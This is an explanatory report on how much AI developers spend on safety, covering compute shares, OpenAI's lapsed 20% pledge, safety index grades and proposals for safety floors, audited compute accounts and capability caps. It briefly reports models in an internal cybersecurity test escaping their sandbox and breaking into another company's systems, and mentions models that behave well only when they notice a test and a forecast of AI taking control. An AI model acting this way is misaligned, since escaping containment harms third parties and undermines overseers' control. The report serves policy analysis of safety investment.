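# How much developers of widely used general-purpose AI should invest in safety

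## What counts as safety investment and what "proportionate" means

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of task. The best known are those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The developer is the company that trains such a model and decides on its release. Safety investment is the money, staff time and computing power that the developer chooses to devote to making the model less likely to cause harm.

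Developers now make this decision on behalf of a large part of the world's population. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced in July 2026 that it had more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). By December, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese-language summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

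How much a company must do before and after releasing an AI model to keep people from harm depends on what counts as safety work, how that work is measured, and what standard the total is judged against. Suppose a company is about to offer a new model to several hundred million people. Some of them will ask about their medicines, some are children, and a few want help with a crime. People who never use the model could also be harmed by what others do with it.

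### The kinds of safety work

Safety work begins before release and goes on for as long as anyone uses the model. It falls into six kinds, here with an example of each:

- Testing before release: biologists check whether the model would help a beginner make a known pathogen.
- Safety training: the developer trains the model on good replies to users who mention suicide, so that it points them towards help.
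- Safeguards in use: a second, smaller model reads incoming requests and blocks one that asks how to make a nerve agent.
- Monitoring and incident response: staff notice that an account is producing scam emails, close it and adjust the filters.
- Security of the model itself: the developer guards the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, so that a thief cannot run a copy without safeguards.
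- Longer-run alignment research: researchers look for ways to tell whether a future model behaves well only because it has noticed a test.

Developers commit to different mixes of safety work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies include measures against misuse of a deployed model, and eleven include protection of the weights. Only seven include an intention to test for everything the model can do, and less thorough testing can make a dangerous model look harmless. Most of the policies also concentrate on severe risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The suicide example above is safety work too, but readers could learn little from such a policy about how well a developer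 does it.

Some of what keeps people safe hardly appears in a budget. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) separated three abilities that safe development needs: building new capabilities safely, tracking and forecasting risk, and holding capabilities back when safety requires it. (Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, but was writing in a personal capacity.) Money buys the first two fairly directly. But a developer that holds back a release for three months may spend nothing extra on safety and still give up three months of revenue, so a count of safety spending will miss what may be its most expensive precaution.

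### Money, staff and compute

Money is the broadest unit because it covers salaries, chips and outside testers. But company accounts rarely list safety spending separately. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides AI companies' spending into computing for research and development (R&D), other computing, staffing, and everything else, and safety costs fall under all four. For Anthropic, Epoch AI could not separate staffing from everything else.

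Staff time is a suitable measure for safety work that depends more on scarce skill than on machines. Outsiders cannot see how staff spend their time, so they use substitutes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of companies' research outputs into safety and everything else, then estimated the safety share over time. Differences in how companies publish distort this measure. Google DeepMind's outputs came from an index of papers, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's came from the front pages of their websites, and the paper advises readers to discount the gap between them. A company that publicises its safety work will also appear to invest more in it than one that does the same work quietly.

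The third unit is compute, the computing power that a developer uses to train, study and run models. Its usual measure is the GPU-hour, one AI chip running for one hour, with a conversion rate between older and newer chips. An advantage of compute is that machines can log it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed it as a public measure. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported the company's caution that this share does not represent the whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a leading model.

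How large a safety activity looks can depend heavily on the unit used to measure it. Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents is large when measured in compute but small when measured in human review. In August 2026, IT之家 reported, a real-time system blocked about one agent action in 47,000, out of more than a billion decisions. Another system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

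Even when investment is measured in a single unit, safety's share depends on the total it is compared with. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish audited accounts of their compute, and gives an invented example. In it, 64% of compute goes to capability research (work meant to make models able to do more), 4% to other R&D, 4% to the classifiers that check for misuse, and most of the rest to serving customers. If we count all of the other R&D as safety research, which is generous, safety takes 4% of the company's compute, 8% with the classifiers included, or about 6% of its R&D compute. A company could accurately report any of these three figures.

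A share, an absolute amount and an outcome can also disagree about the same company. Here is an invented developer in two successive years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $1 billion | $4 billion | |
| Safety spending | $100 million | $200 million | better |
| Safety share | 10% | 5% | worse |
| Users | 100 million | 500 million | |
| Serious harms per million users | 10 | 4 | better |
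| People seriously harmed | 1,000 | 2,000 | worse |

The developer can truthfully say that it doubled its safety budget and more than halved the risk to each user, while a critic can truthfully reply that safety's share of the total budget halved and twice as many people were harmed. The share is evidence of the developer's priorities, and the absolute amount limits what it can buy. The people affected care about outcomes, which would settle most arguments if anyone could observe them reliably. Nobody can do that for rare disasters, because several years without one could reflect either safety or luck, which is why much of the debate is about inputs.

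### Where safety and capability work overlap

All these measurements depend on separating safety work from capability work, which is often impossible. Training on human feedback is the standard example. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those preferences, then adjusts the first model so that its answers score well. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 in 2022. Human raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion. The newly trained models also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs when instructed to be respectful. The training helped turn a research tool into something that a company could offer to the public. Because the same work made the models both more useful and less harmful, its cost cannot be divided between capability and safety.

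Most people who have drawn a line between safety and capability work count doubtful cases as capability work. Dean and Larsen count compute as capability work if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect measure. They would rather label some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research pass as something else, because they want a limit on capability compute that companies cannot escape by renaming projects.

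Under that rule, training on human feedback counts as capability work, not safety work. The resulting total is best read as a minimum for the developer's safety investment. A looser rule would credit the developer with more, but it would also give developers a reason to relabel capability work as safety work once anyone set a target for the total.

Testing raises the same difficulty. In the forum thread *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain*, one participant objected that a benchmark of AI research skill is most valuable to someone building an AI to do research, because it shows where to improve. The objection is fair, but a developer that has promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of skill needs some way to find out whether it has, and the benchmark also provides that.

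### Expected harm, externality and marginal return

Three terms from economics run through the disagreement about how much to spend. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Where several harms are possible, one adds up the products:

expected harm = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + …

Here each p is a probability and each h the size of the harm. The formula puts common small failures and rare large ones on one scale. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice on dosage once in 10 million conversations. With a billion conversations a week, that is 100 cases a week. Now suppose there is one chance in 10,000 each year that the model helps someone cause a disaster that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, although in almost every year the actual toll is zero. The first figure grows roughly in proportion to the number of users. The second depends on whether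 any user has both the wish and the means to cause such a disaster, so one new user could raise it sharply. Developers use expected harm too. One threshold for weapons risk in the Google DeepMind policy reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* depends on whether a model's help to actors with low to medium resources adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

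An externality is a loss that falls on people other than those who made the decision. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes a clear case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI chose to run the test, but the break-in harmed Hugging Face. A developer that weighs only its own losses will therefore tend to spend less on safety than would be best for everyone.

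Marginal return is the harm prevented by the next unit of safety spending, and it can differ sharply from the average. If the first million dollars of filtering stops 900 of 1,000 dangerous requests and the second million stops 50 more, the average return is 475 requests per million dollars, but the marginal return has fallen to 50. The return also depends on what the money is spent on. In an example Epoch AI gives from capability research, a small amount of reasoning training lifted OpenAI's o1 model well above GPT-4o on hard science and mathematics questions, while the same compute spent on more initial training would have achieved almost nothing. If safety work behaves similarly, two developers with equal budgets could prevent very different amounts of harm.

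### Three meanings of "proportionate"

Nearly everyone agrees that safety investment should be proportionate, but people in this debate use the word to mean at least three different things.

"Proportionate" can mean in proportion to the developer's resources, so that a rich company should invest more than a poor one. This standard is easy to state and check, but resources depend on income, and income is a poor guide to how many people a product could hurt. Only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays, for example. A start-up with little money may also release a model as dangerous as a large company's.

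"Proportionate" can also mean in proportion to the risk. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body supported by several large developers. Its *Issue Brief* describes proposals to keep safety measures "proportionate to model capabilities", using training compute as a proxy until better measures exist. Company policies follow a similar logic. OpenAI's, for instance, requires safeguards before deployment once a model reaches a "High" level of capability, and during development as well once it reaches a "Critical" level. But risk also depends on how many people use a model and who they are. A middling model with a billion users can carry more expected harm than a stronger one used by a thousand vetted customers, and a threshold based only on capability does not account for this.

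The last meaning of "proportionate" is in proportion to what other developers in the same position do. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared include conditions for halting a deployment, so a developer with no such conditions differs from most of its peers. This standard is realistic because competitors already meet it, but they may all be doing too little. Comparing developers also requires figures that follow one definition, which the audited accounts that Dean and Larsen propose would supply.

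A small developer with a dangerous model could invest enough in safety relative to its resources and its peers' practice, but far too little for the risk its model poses. A large developer with a cautiously designed product could invest enough for the risk but too little by the other two measures. Much of the dispute over the right level of investment is about which of these measures should take priority.

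There are six views on how much developers should invest in safety. The first is that every developer should devote a set share of its budget or compute to safety. The second is that spending should rise until the next dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected harm, counting harm to everyone. The third is that customers, investors and the fear of scandal already push developers to spend enough. The fourth, a legal and moral view, is that developers should take reasonable care, meaning they should do what a sensible actor would do to avoid harming others. The fifth is that most of the work should fall to public institutions and to deployers, the organisations that build a developer's model into their own products and services. The sixth and most demanding is that a developer must not release a model until it has shown the risk to be acceptable. These views differ on how much harm wide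 use causes, whether more spending reduces it, and whether competition excuses a developer that spends less.

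## What developers spend on safety now

Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its R&D compute went to safety in the week from July 13 to July 20, 2026, IT之家 reported. This is the most direct public figure on how much a large developer invests in safety.

Anthropic published the estimate in September, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company measures compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Rivals who agreed to slow down would want to check on one another, and the number of chips they use is easier to verify than their intentions. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if such an agreement is reached.

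### What the 6% covers

Anthropic defined safety research narrowly. Its estimate excludes work that improved both the capability and the safety of a model, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers. The company calls the estimate conservative for these reasons.

Safety's share doubles to about 12% if one counts only the research and development that AI itself carries out. IT之家 did not explain the difference, but the narrower total probably leaves out the large training runs, which use a lot of compute and mostly serve capability. That would fit Anthropic's remark that safety research seldom needs as much compute as training a leading model.

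A single week is also a short sample. Suppose a developer uses 6 units of compute for safety research in one week and 94 for the rest of its R&D, and a big training run accounts for half of the 94. After the run ends and before another begins, the same 6 units are part of a total of 53, so safety's share rises from 6% to 11% without any extra safety work. Anthropic describes its metrics as prototypes and plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations enough access to verify them.

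### What the share filing adds

Converting a share of R&D compute into a share of all compute requires knowing how much of all compute goes to R&D. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) cites the filing for the first half of the year, when compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion and revenue was $16.286 billion.

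The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, worked out from "one frontier lab's 2026 accounts" that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. Gan does not name the lab beside this figure, but the paper quotes Anthropic's filing on how the company uses its chips, so the accounts are almost certainly Anthropic's. If all of that 73% is research and development, then:

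safety's share of all compute ≈ 6% × 73% ≈ 4.4%

This figure is rough and could be too high or too low. Compute that does not serve paying customers may still serve free users or sit idle. If only half of Anthropic's compute went to R&D, safety research would take 3% of the total. But 73% is a minimum, and at 90% safety research would take 5.4%. The calculation also assumes that one week in July was typical and that a share of spending equals the same share of chip time. The result cannot exceed 6% unless the definition of safety work is broader. Counting classifiers as safety work would raise the figure, perhaps considerably. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical accounts, classifiers use as much compute as all the R&D that does not advance capability.

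If the $8.945 billion expense EconoTimes reported covers the same compute as Gan's 4.4%, safety compute cost about $390 million for the half-year, or 2.4% of revenue. This estimate excludes salaries, outside testers and security staff.

The share matters more as the total grows. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the filing, puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, so one percentage point is worth $8 billion. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. The company also says that demand has historically exceeded its supply. Chip time used for safety research is therefore usually time that Anthropic could have sold or used to build a stronger model.

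It is less clear whether the filing reports safety spending separately. Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways include the company's cash, its compute commitments and its control by the founders, but no safety budget. This suggests, but does not prove, that investors received no such figure. Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety to sound like a normal company. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose, but this duty does not set an amount for safety.

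### Counting people and publications

Olson (2026) estimated in a March column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner carries some 300 to 400 passengers, so the comparison implies a few hundred people. Olson called the estimate rough, and likened investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making models more powerful.

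Even if the number is right, it depends on who counts as a safety worker. Outsiders usually have little information beyond job titles and public profiles. A developer might have 100 people with "safety" in their titles and another 600 engineers who each spend a fifth of their time on filters, testing or abuse investigations. Counting titles gives 100, but the work amounts to 220 full-time jobs. Counting titles would overstate the work at a company whose safety staff spend half their time preparing product launches.

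Headcount is also becoming a less useful measure of safety investment as AI takes over research tasks. IT之家 reported that by August 2026 Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that the model does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. A safety team that shrinks from 200 people to 50 in a year may still complete more experiments than before if it directs thousands of AI agents.

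*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, published in January 2026, covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, which the author had expected to look best. Anthropic may have come to do relatively less safety research. The author also raised the possibility that it did as much as before but began to publish more about products such as its coding tool.

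The method cannot distinguish between these explanations because it gives every publication equal weight. A three-year research programme that produces one paper counts the same as a short announcement. OpenAI's 59 posts also span about ten years, roughly six a year, so two or three posts could noticeably change its share for any one year.

### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of developers. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, published in July, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall results and the grades for two of the areas.

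| Developer | Overall grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Previous grade (winter 2025) | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D- | F |
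| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F | F |

"Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers. "Current harms" covers matters closer to everyday use, including scores on safety benchmarks, user privacy and the handling of serious incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored much better on current harms than on risk assessment, while Meta scored slightly worse on current harms than on risk assessment. A developer can evidently work on how its chatbot behaves while doing little to find out how the model could be misused.

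These grades do not measure spending. None of the 37 indicators is a budget, a headcount or a share of compute, and a company could improve on several cheaply, for instance by publishing its whistleblowing policy. Others, such as trials of whether a model helps people do dangerous tasks, are expensive. The grades also reward openness. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai all answered the institute's survey and took the top five places. More careful companies may have been more willing to answer, or answering may have earned credit that companies that didn't respond could not get.

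The index nevertheless gives some idea of safety work at companies about which little other evidence exists. Reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI, although the company did not answer the survey and could have safety staff whom outsiders cannot see. They described two layers of safety work at Alibaba Cloud, one in the team that builds its Qwen models and one in the company's security team. They credited Z.ai with some safety research built into its products. DeepSeek had published no safety framework, and the reviewers attributed much of its rating to Chinese regulation rather than to its own initiative. They also criticised four top-rated companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, for weakening their pledges to pause development.

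### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of a specific amount for safety in July 2023. As Gan recounts, the company pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. This means making sure that AI far more capable than people does what its developers intend. OpenAI set up a team for this work called Superalignment, led by the researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

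The pledge was smaller than "20% for safety" suggests. It applied to the compute that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and the company has obtained far more since. It was also unclear whether the team would get a fifth of that base in every year or a fifth of it spread over the four years. Suppose the base supplied 100 units of compute a year, and OpenAI's total then doubled annually. The two readings give these shares of the total:

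| Year | Total compute | Share if the team gets 20 units every year | Share if it gets 20 units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

With these hypothetical growth figures, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full and still have given the work a smaller share by the fourth year than Anthropic's estimated 4.4%.

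By most accounts, OpenAI did not keep the promise. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Later that month, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike's public statement is consistent with their account.

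Superalignment was only one part of OpenAI's safety work. Other teams worked on refusals, misuse and testing throughout, so a shortfall there does not show how much the company spent on safety in total. The episode does show how hard it is to check this kind of pledge from outside. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how much compute the company had secured or how much of it the team used. Proposals for independently audited accounts, such as *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), would close this gap.

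### Time for testing

A developer can also reduce its investment in safety without cutting its budget, by allowing less time for testing before a release. In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had been giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous abilities, down from months. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. One of them told the newspaper that testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only after two months.

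OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. This is partly reasonable, because a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, which would take a team of people weeks. But an automated test looks for problems that someone has already thought of. The GPT-4 tester described problems that people discovered by working with the model for a long time, and more computing power does not obviously replace that work.

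The reports also do not show that OpenAI tested less than its competitors. In the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute ranked it first for risk assessment because of its wide range of evaluations and use of outside testers. But the reviewers urged the company to assess the risks of using a new model internally before its staff use it widely, rather than afterwards. OpenAI may therefore run more kinds of tests than its rivals but run some of them too late or too quickly.

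### The work that each measure misses

The same safety work can look very different under these measures. For example, a team might train a chatbot to respond well when a user mentions suicide. If the training also improves the chatbot's general conversation, Anthropic's method leaves the compute used for that training out of the safety total. The psychologists who advise the team may be contractors, whom a headcount would miss. The team may publish nothing, because its results go straight into the product. The Future of Life Institute might pick up some of the work through benchmark scores or the company's handling of incidents. If the team persuades managers to delay a release, none of these figures include the cost of the delay.

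Measures of safety investment shouldn't treat activities that need little compute as negligible, because some of the most useful safety work, such as investigating abusive accounts or deciding whether a test result should stop a release, needs hardly any. Westover and Sheffield do treat such activities as negligible, but they are defining capability work, and activities that need little compute should do little to speed up AI.

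Based on these figures, research devoted purely to safety probably takes between 3% and 6% of Anthropic's compute. The figures do not cover everything Anthropic spends on safety, which could be a noticeably larger or smaller share of its budget once staff, classifiers and security are included. Ranking developers by spending would require figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies, compiled by the same rules as Anthropic's. The grades and publication counts cannot replace those figures.

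## The view that a set share should go to safety

The simplest rule for safety investment is that a developer sets aside a fixed minimum share of its budget or compute for safety, say a tenth or a quarter, before dividing up the rest. A legislator can write the rule in one line, and an auditor can check it against accounts or computer logs. The amount also grows with the company, without renegotiation. If a developer's compute doubles every six months, a 5% share provides twice as much compute for safety after six months. OpenAI's 20% pledge lacked this feature because it applied only to the compute the company had secured by 2023.

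People can also adopt a fixed share before they agree on the size of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% won't agree on the costs and benefits of safety spending, but both might accept 10% for safety as better than the present level. Inside a company, when chips are scarce, a manager with a promising new model can nearly always find a good reason to borrow some from the safety team. With a fixed share, safety staff don't have to defend their allocation every month.

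### A third of the research budget

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors (2023) made the best-known call for a fixed share in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in 2024. They urged major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. Bengio and Hinton pioneered the methods behind today's AI, and their co-authors included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several specialists in law and governance.

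Their main reason was that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". A developer that fails to prepare for a real danger may not get a second chance, while preparing for one that never comes loses some money and time. They also thought the field had neglected safety, citing an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about it. They believed that more research might solve the open problems and that bigger models alone would not, but they conceded that nobody knows whether technical work can solve these problems in time.

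Bengio and colleagues meant the one-third share to cover work on honesty, reliability in unfamiliar situations, understanding how models work inside, reducing bias, testing for dangerous abilities and defending society against misuse. This is much broader than the definition used for Anthropic's 6%, so part of the gap between 6% and 33% comes from the difference in definitions.

The paper contains no calculation to support a third rather than a fifth or a half, only the remark that the amount should be comparable to funding for capabilities. A third fits that description loosely, since a company could spend the other two thirds on capabilities. A supporter can reply that precision hardly matters yet. If the present share is a few percent and the right one lies anywhere between 15% and 50%, a third is a large step in the right direction. That is a good reply for a public appeal, but a weaker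 one for a law under which a company at 30% would pay a fine and one at 34% would not.

The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) is one of the few attempts to derive a number. (ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for how capable a model is.) ptd took the midpoint of the 20–30% of capital costs that nuclear plants often spend on safety. But nuclear engineers work out what it takes to meet specific requirements, such as keeping the core cool after a power failure, and the safety share follows from the cost of doing so rather than from a target. Much of the money for AI safety would instead pay for research into problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

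### Floors for customers and for published research

A more detailed proposal appeared in August 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The project is a group that forecasts AI progress and suggests policy. Its plan has several options, one of which sets minimum shares, or floors, for two uses of compute:

1. The US government requires each leading developer to use at least a set share of its compute, such as 70%, for inference for outside customers. Inference means running a finished model to answer users.
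2. The government also sets a floor for safety research that the developer publishes. This floor starts near 5%, low enough to do little damage even if companies spend all of it on capability research.
3. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies check both shares. They also check that the results and code of the safety research come out, apart from agreed exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's design.
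4. The government adjusts the rules until the published work brings safety progress without much capability progress. It then raises the safety floor, perhaps to 25%.

Under the final version, 5% of compute would remain for capability research. The main purpose is to slow that research, and the customer floor lets companies keep earning in the meantime. A developer could get around the customer floor by counting an outside firm as a customer, having it generate training data with the developer's model, and then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.

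If companies must publish the research they do with the set share, auditors don't have to judge what counts as safety. A company knows far more about its own experiments than a regulator does, so an auditor who had to make that judgement would regularly face capability projects relabelled as safety. Checking whether the research was published is much easier. Publication also discourages a company from using the share for capability research, because it would pay for all the chips and then give the results to its competitors.

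The compulsory floor weakens this deterrent. Once a company has to spend a quarter of its compute on published work, the chips cost the same whether it studies how models deceive or how to train them faster. Faster training would lower the company's costs even if every rival copied the method. If all developers reasoned this way, the published research would speed up the whole industry. Outsiders could at least see this happening, and the government could respond before raising the floor.

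The AI Futures Project expects even honest safety work to advance capabilities somewhat. In its forecast, the 25% of compute that goes to safety also helps capability research as much as another 5% of compute would, raising the effective amount for capability research from 5% to 10%.

Publication also makes some safety research less useful. A company will not want to publish experiments run on its newest production code, because the code or the ideas in it could leak. It may instead study an older or simpler system, whose faults may differ from those of the model the public uses. The project therefore also considers a design in which the research stays private. Auditors would confirm that it is safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using the findings in its main models, and the government would adjust the floor to allow for that gain. This would keep the research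 relevant, but it would require the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

A fixed share is also hard for a government to use against a company it dislikes, because every leading company faces the same number. A company could still bribe officials to overlook a breach, but the AI Futures Project argues that people would catch this more easily than a biased judgement about how risky a model is.

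### What each percentage is a percentage of

A third of a research budget, 25% of all compute and 6% of research compute are shares of different totals, so comparing them requires an assumption about how a company divides its compute. The table again counts 73% of Anthropic's compute as R&D. It also relies on the assumption that companies divide their research budgets in the same way as their research compute.

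| Amount for safety | Share of R&D compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate for July 2026 | 6% | 4.4% |
| AI Futures Project's starting floor, without a customer floor | 7% | 5% |
| The third that Bengio and colleagues requested | 33% | 24% |
| A 25% floor, without a customer floor | 34% | 25% |
| A 25% floor with a 70% customer floor | 83% | 25% |

For a company like Anthropic, one third of research and one quarter of all compute are almost the same amount. The customer floor makes the difference. It leaves only 30 points of compute for everything else, so:

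safety's share of research compute = 25 ÷ (100 − 70) ≈ 83%

Under the full proposal of 25% for safety, a company would do much more than enlarge its safety team, because it would spend five times as much research compute on safety as on capability. The starting floor of 5% is close to what Anthropic probably uses already, so at first Anthropic would mainly have to publish more.

If safety gets a fixed share of research, its share of total spending can also change without anyone making a decision about safety. According to estimates that Gan collected, OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into R&D in 2024 and about half in 2025. A third of that R&D compute would have been 25% of all its compute in 2024 and 17% in 2025.

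For a product with a billion users, setting safety investment as a share of all compute has a clear advantage over setting it as a share of R&D compute, because it grows with use. Suppose a developer uses 60 units of compute for R&D and 40 to serve customers, and customer use then doubles to 80 units. A safety budget of a third of R&D compute would stay at 20 units, while a budget of a quarter of all compute would rise from 25 units to 35. A share of all compute still doesn't account for who the users are or what the model could help them do.

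### Audited accounts and a cap on capability research

These shares mean little unless someone can check them. Lifland argues that nearly every rule for slowing AI development needs audited accounts of compute, even if the rule doesn't mention compute. Otherwise, a developer could follow the rule on the chips that auditors can see and break it on the others.

Dean and Larsen described in November 2026 how the accounts could work. The company logs every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on what kind of chip, for how long and with which code and data. Staff and AI classifiers then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, convert different chips into a common unit and estimate how many chips were idle. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error, and an outside auditor verifies them. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through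 a channel where false reports carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework required by SB 53, a California law, and later moving to financial disclosures.

The published report would also describe a random sample of the projects that the company did not count as capability work, perhaps 30 of them. Larger projects would be more likely to appear. This gives outsiders a real chance of noticing relabelled work. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capability research, the chance that at least one such project appears among 30 is:

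1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If only 2% did, the chance would fall to about 45%. Readers would also have to recognise the project from the company's own description, so the sample works better against large-scale cheating than against small amounts in many places.

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version could withstand companies under pressure to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reports using 15% for capability research might really be using 21%. If it had started at 64%, it would still have slowed down a great deal. But the same error would make a 5% safety floor impossible to verify, because all of the reported safety work could be something else.

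A large shift is what Dean and Larsen want. They propose a cap on capability research instead of a floor for safety, and they illustrate it with the same invented company as before:

| Use of compute (illustrative) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

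Most of the compute that leaves capability research goes to customers. Other R&D rises to 37% of all R&D, somewhat above the third that Bengio and colleagues requested, but a cap does not guarantee this increase. A company could meet the cap by giving all the freed compute to customers, and its safety research would not grow. Someone who mainly wants more safety work therefore also needs a minimum for safety research.

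Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the start of explosive AI self-improvement by a year. They think this delay would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking control, and they would use the year to put longer-lasting rules in place.

A cap also brings back the problem of separating capability research from other research. Westover and Sheffield set three tests for a definition of capability work: limiting the work must substantially slow AI progress, the limit must still do so when companies rename or rearrange their projects, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on which activities count. The safest definition would count everything an AI company does. They propose a narrower one, partly so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety and partly to preserve public access to models, which spreads power and knowledge of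 what the models can do.

Their definition exempts "narrow safety" work and "narrow product development". If disputes over the exemptions became too hard to settle, they would consider dropping one or both. Dropping the safety exemption would be a bad result for anyone who wants more safety research, because research on detecting deception would then come out of the same capped 15% as the next training run.

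In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) agrees that limits on inputs such as compute are easy to measure and agree to, but thinks they "seem fairly easy to game". Leicht would combine them with safety standards that a developer has to meet before going further and with limits on the speed of progress itself. Another option is to make developers do their research with models that are several months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judged compute caps about as good as this option or slightly better, and preferred using both together.

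### Whether developers could use the money well

A 25% floor would be a very large increase. For Anthropic, it would have come to about $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly six times what its safety research probably used. By one rough estimate, only a few hundred people across the industry focus on making AI safe. A sudden increase in funding could lead companies to hire people who lack the skills, or to choose experiments because they are large.

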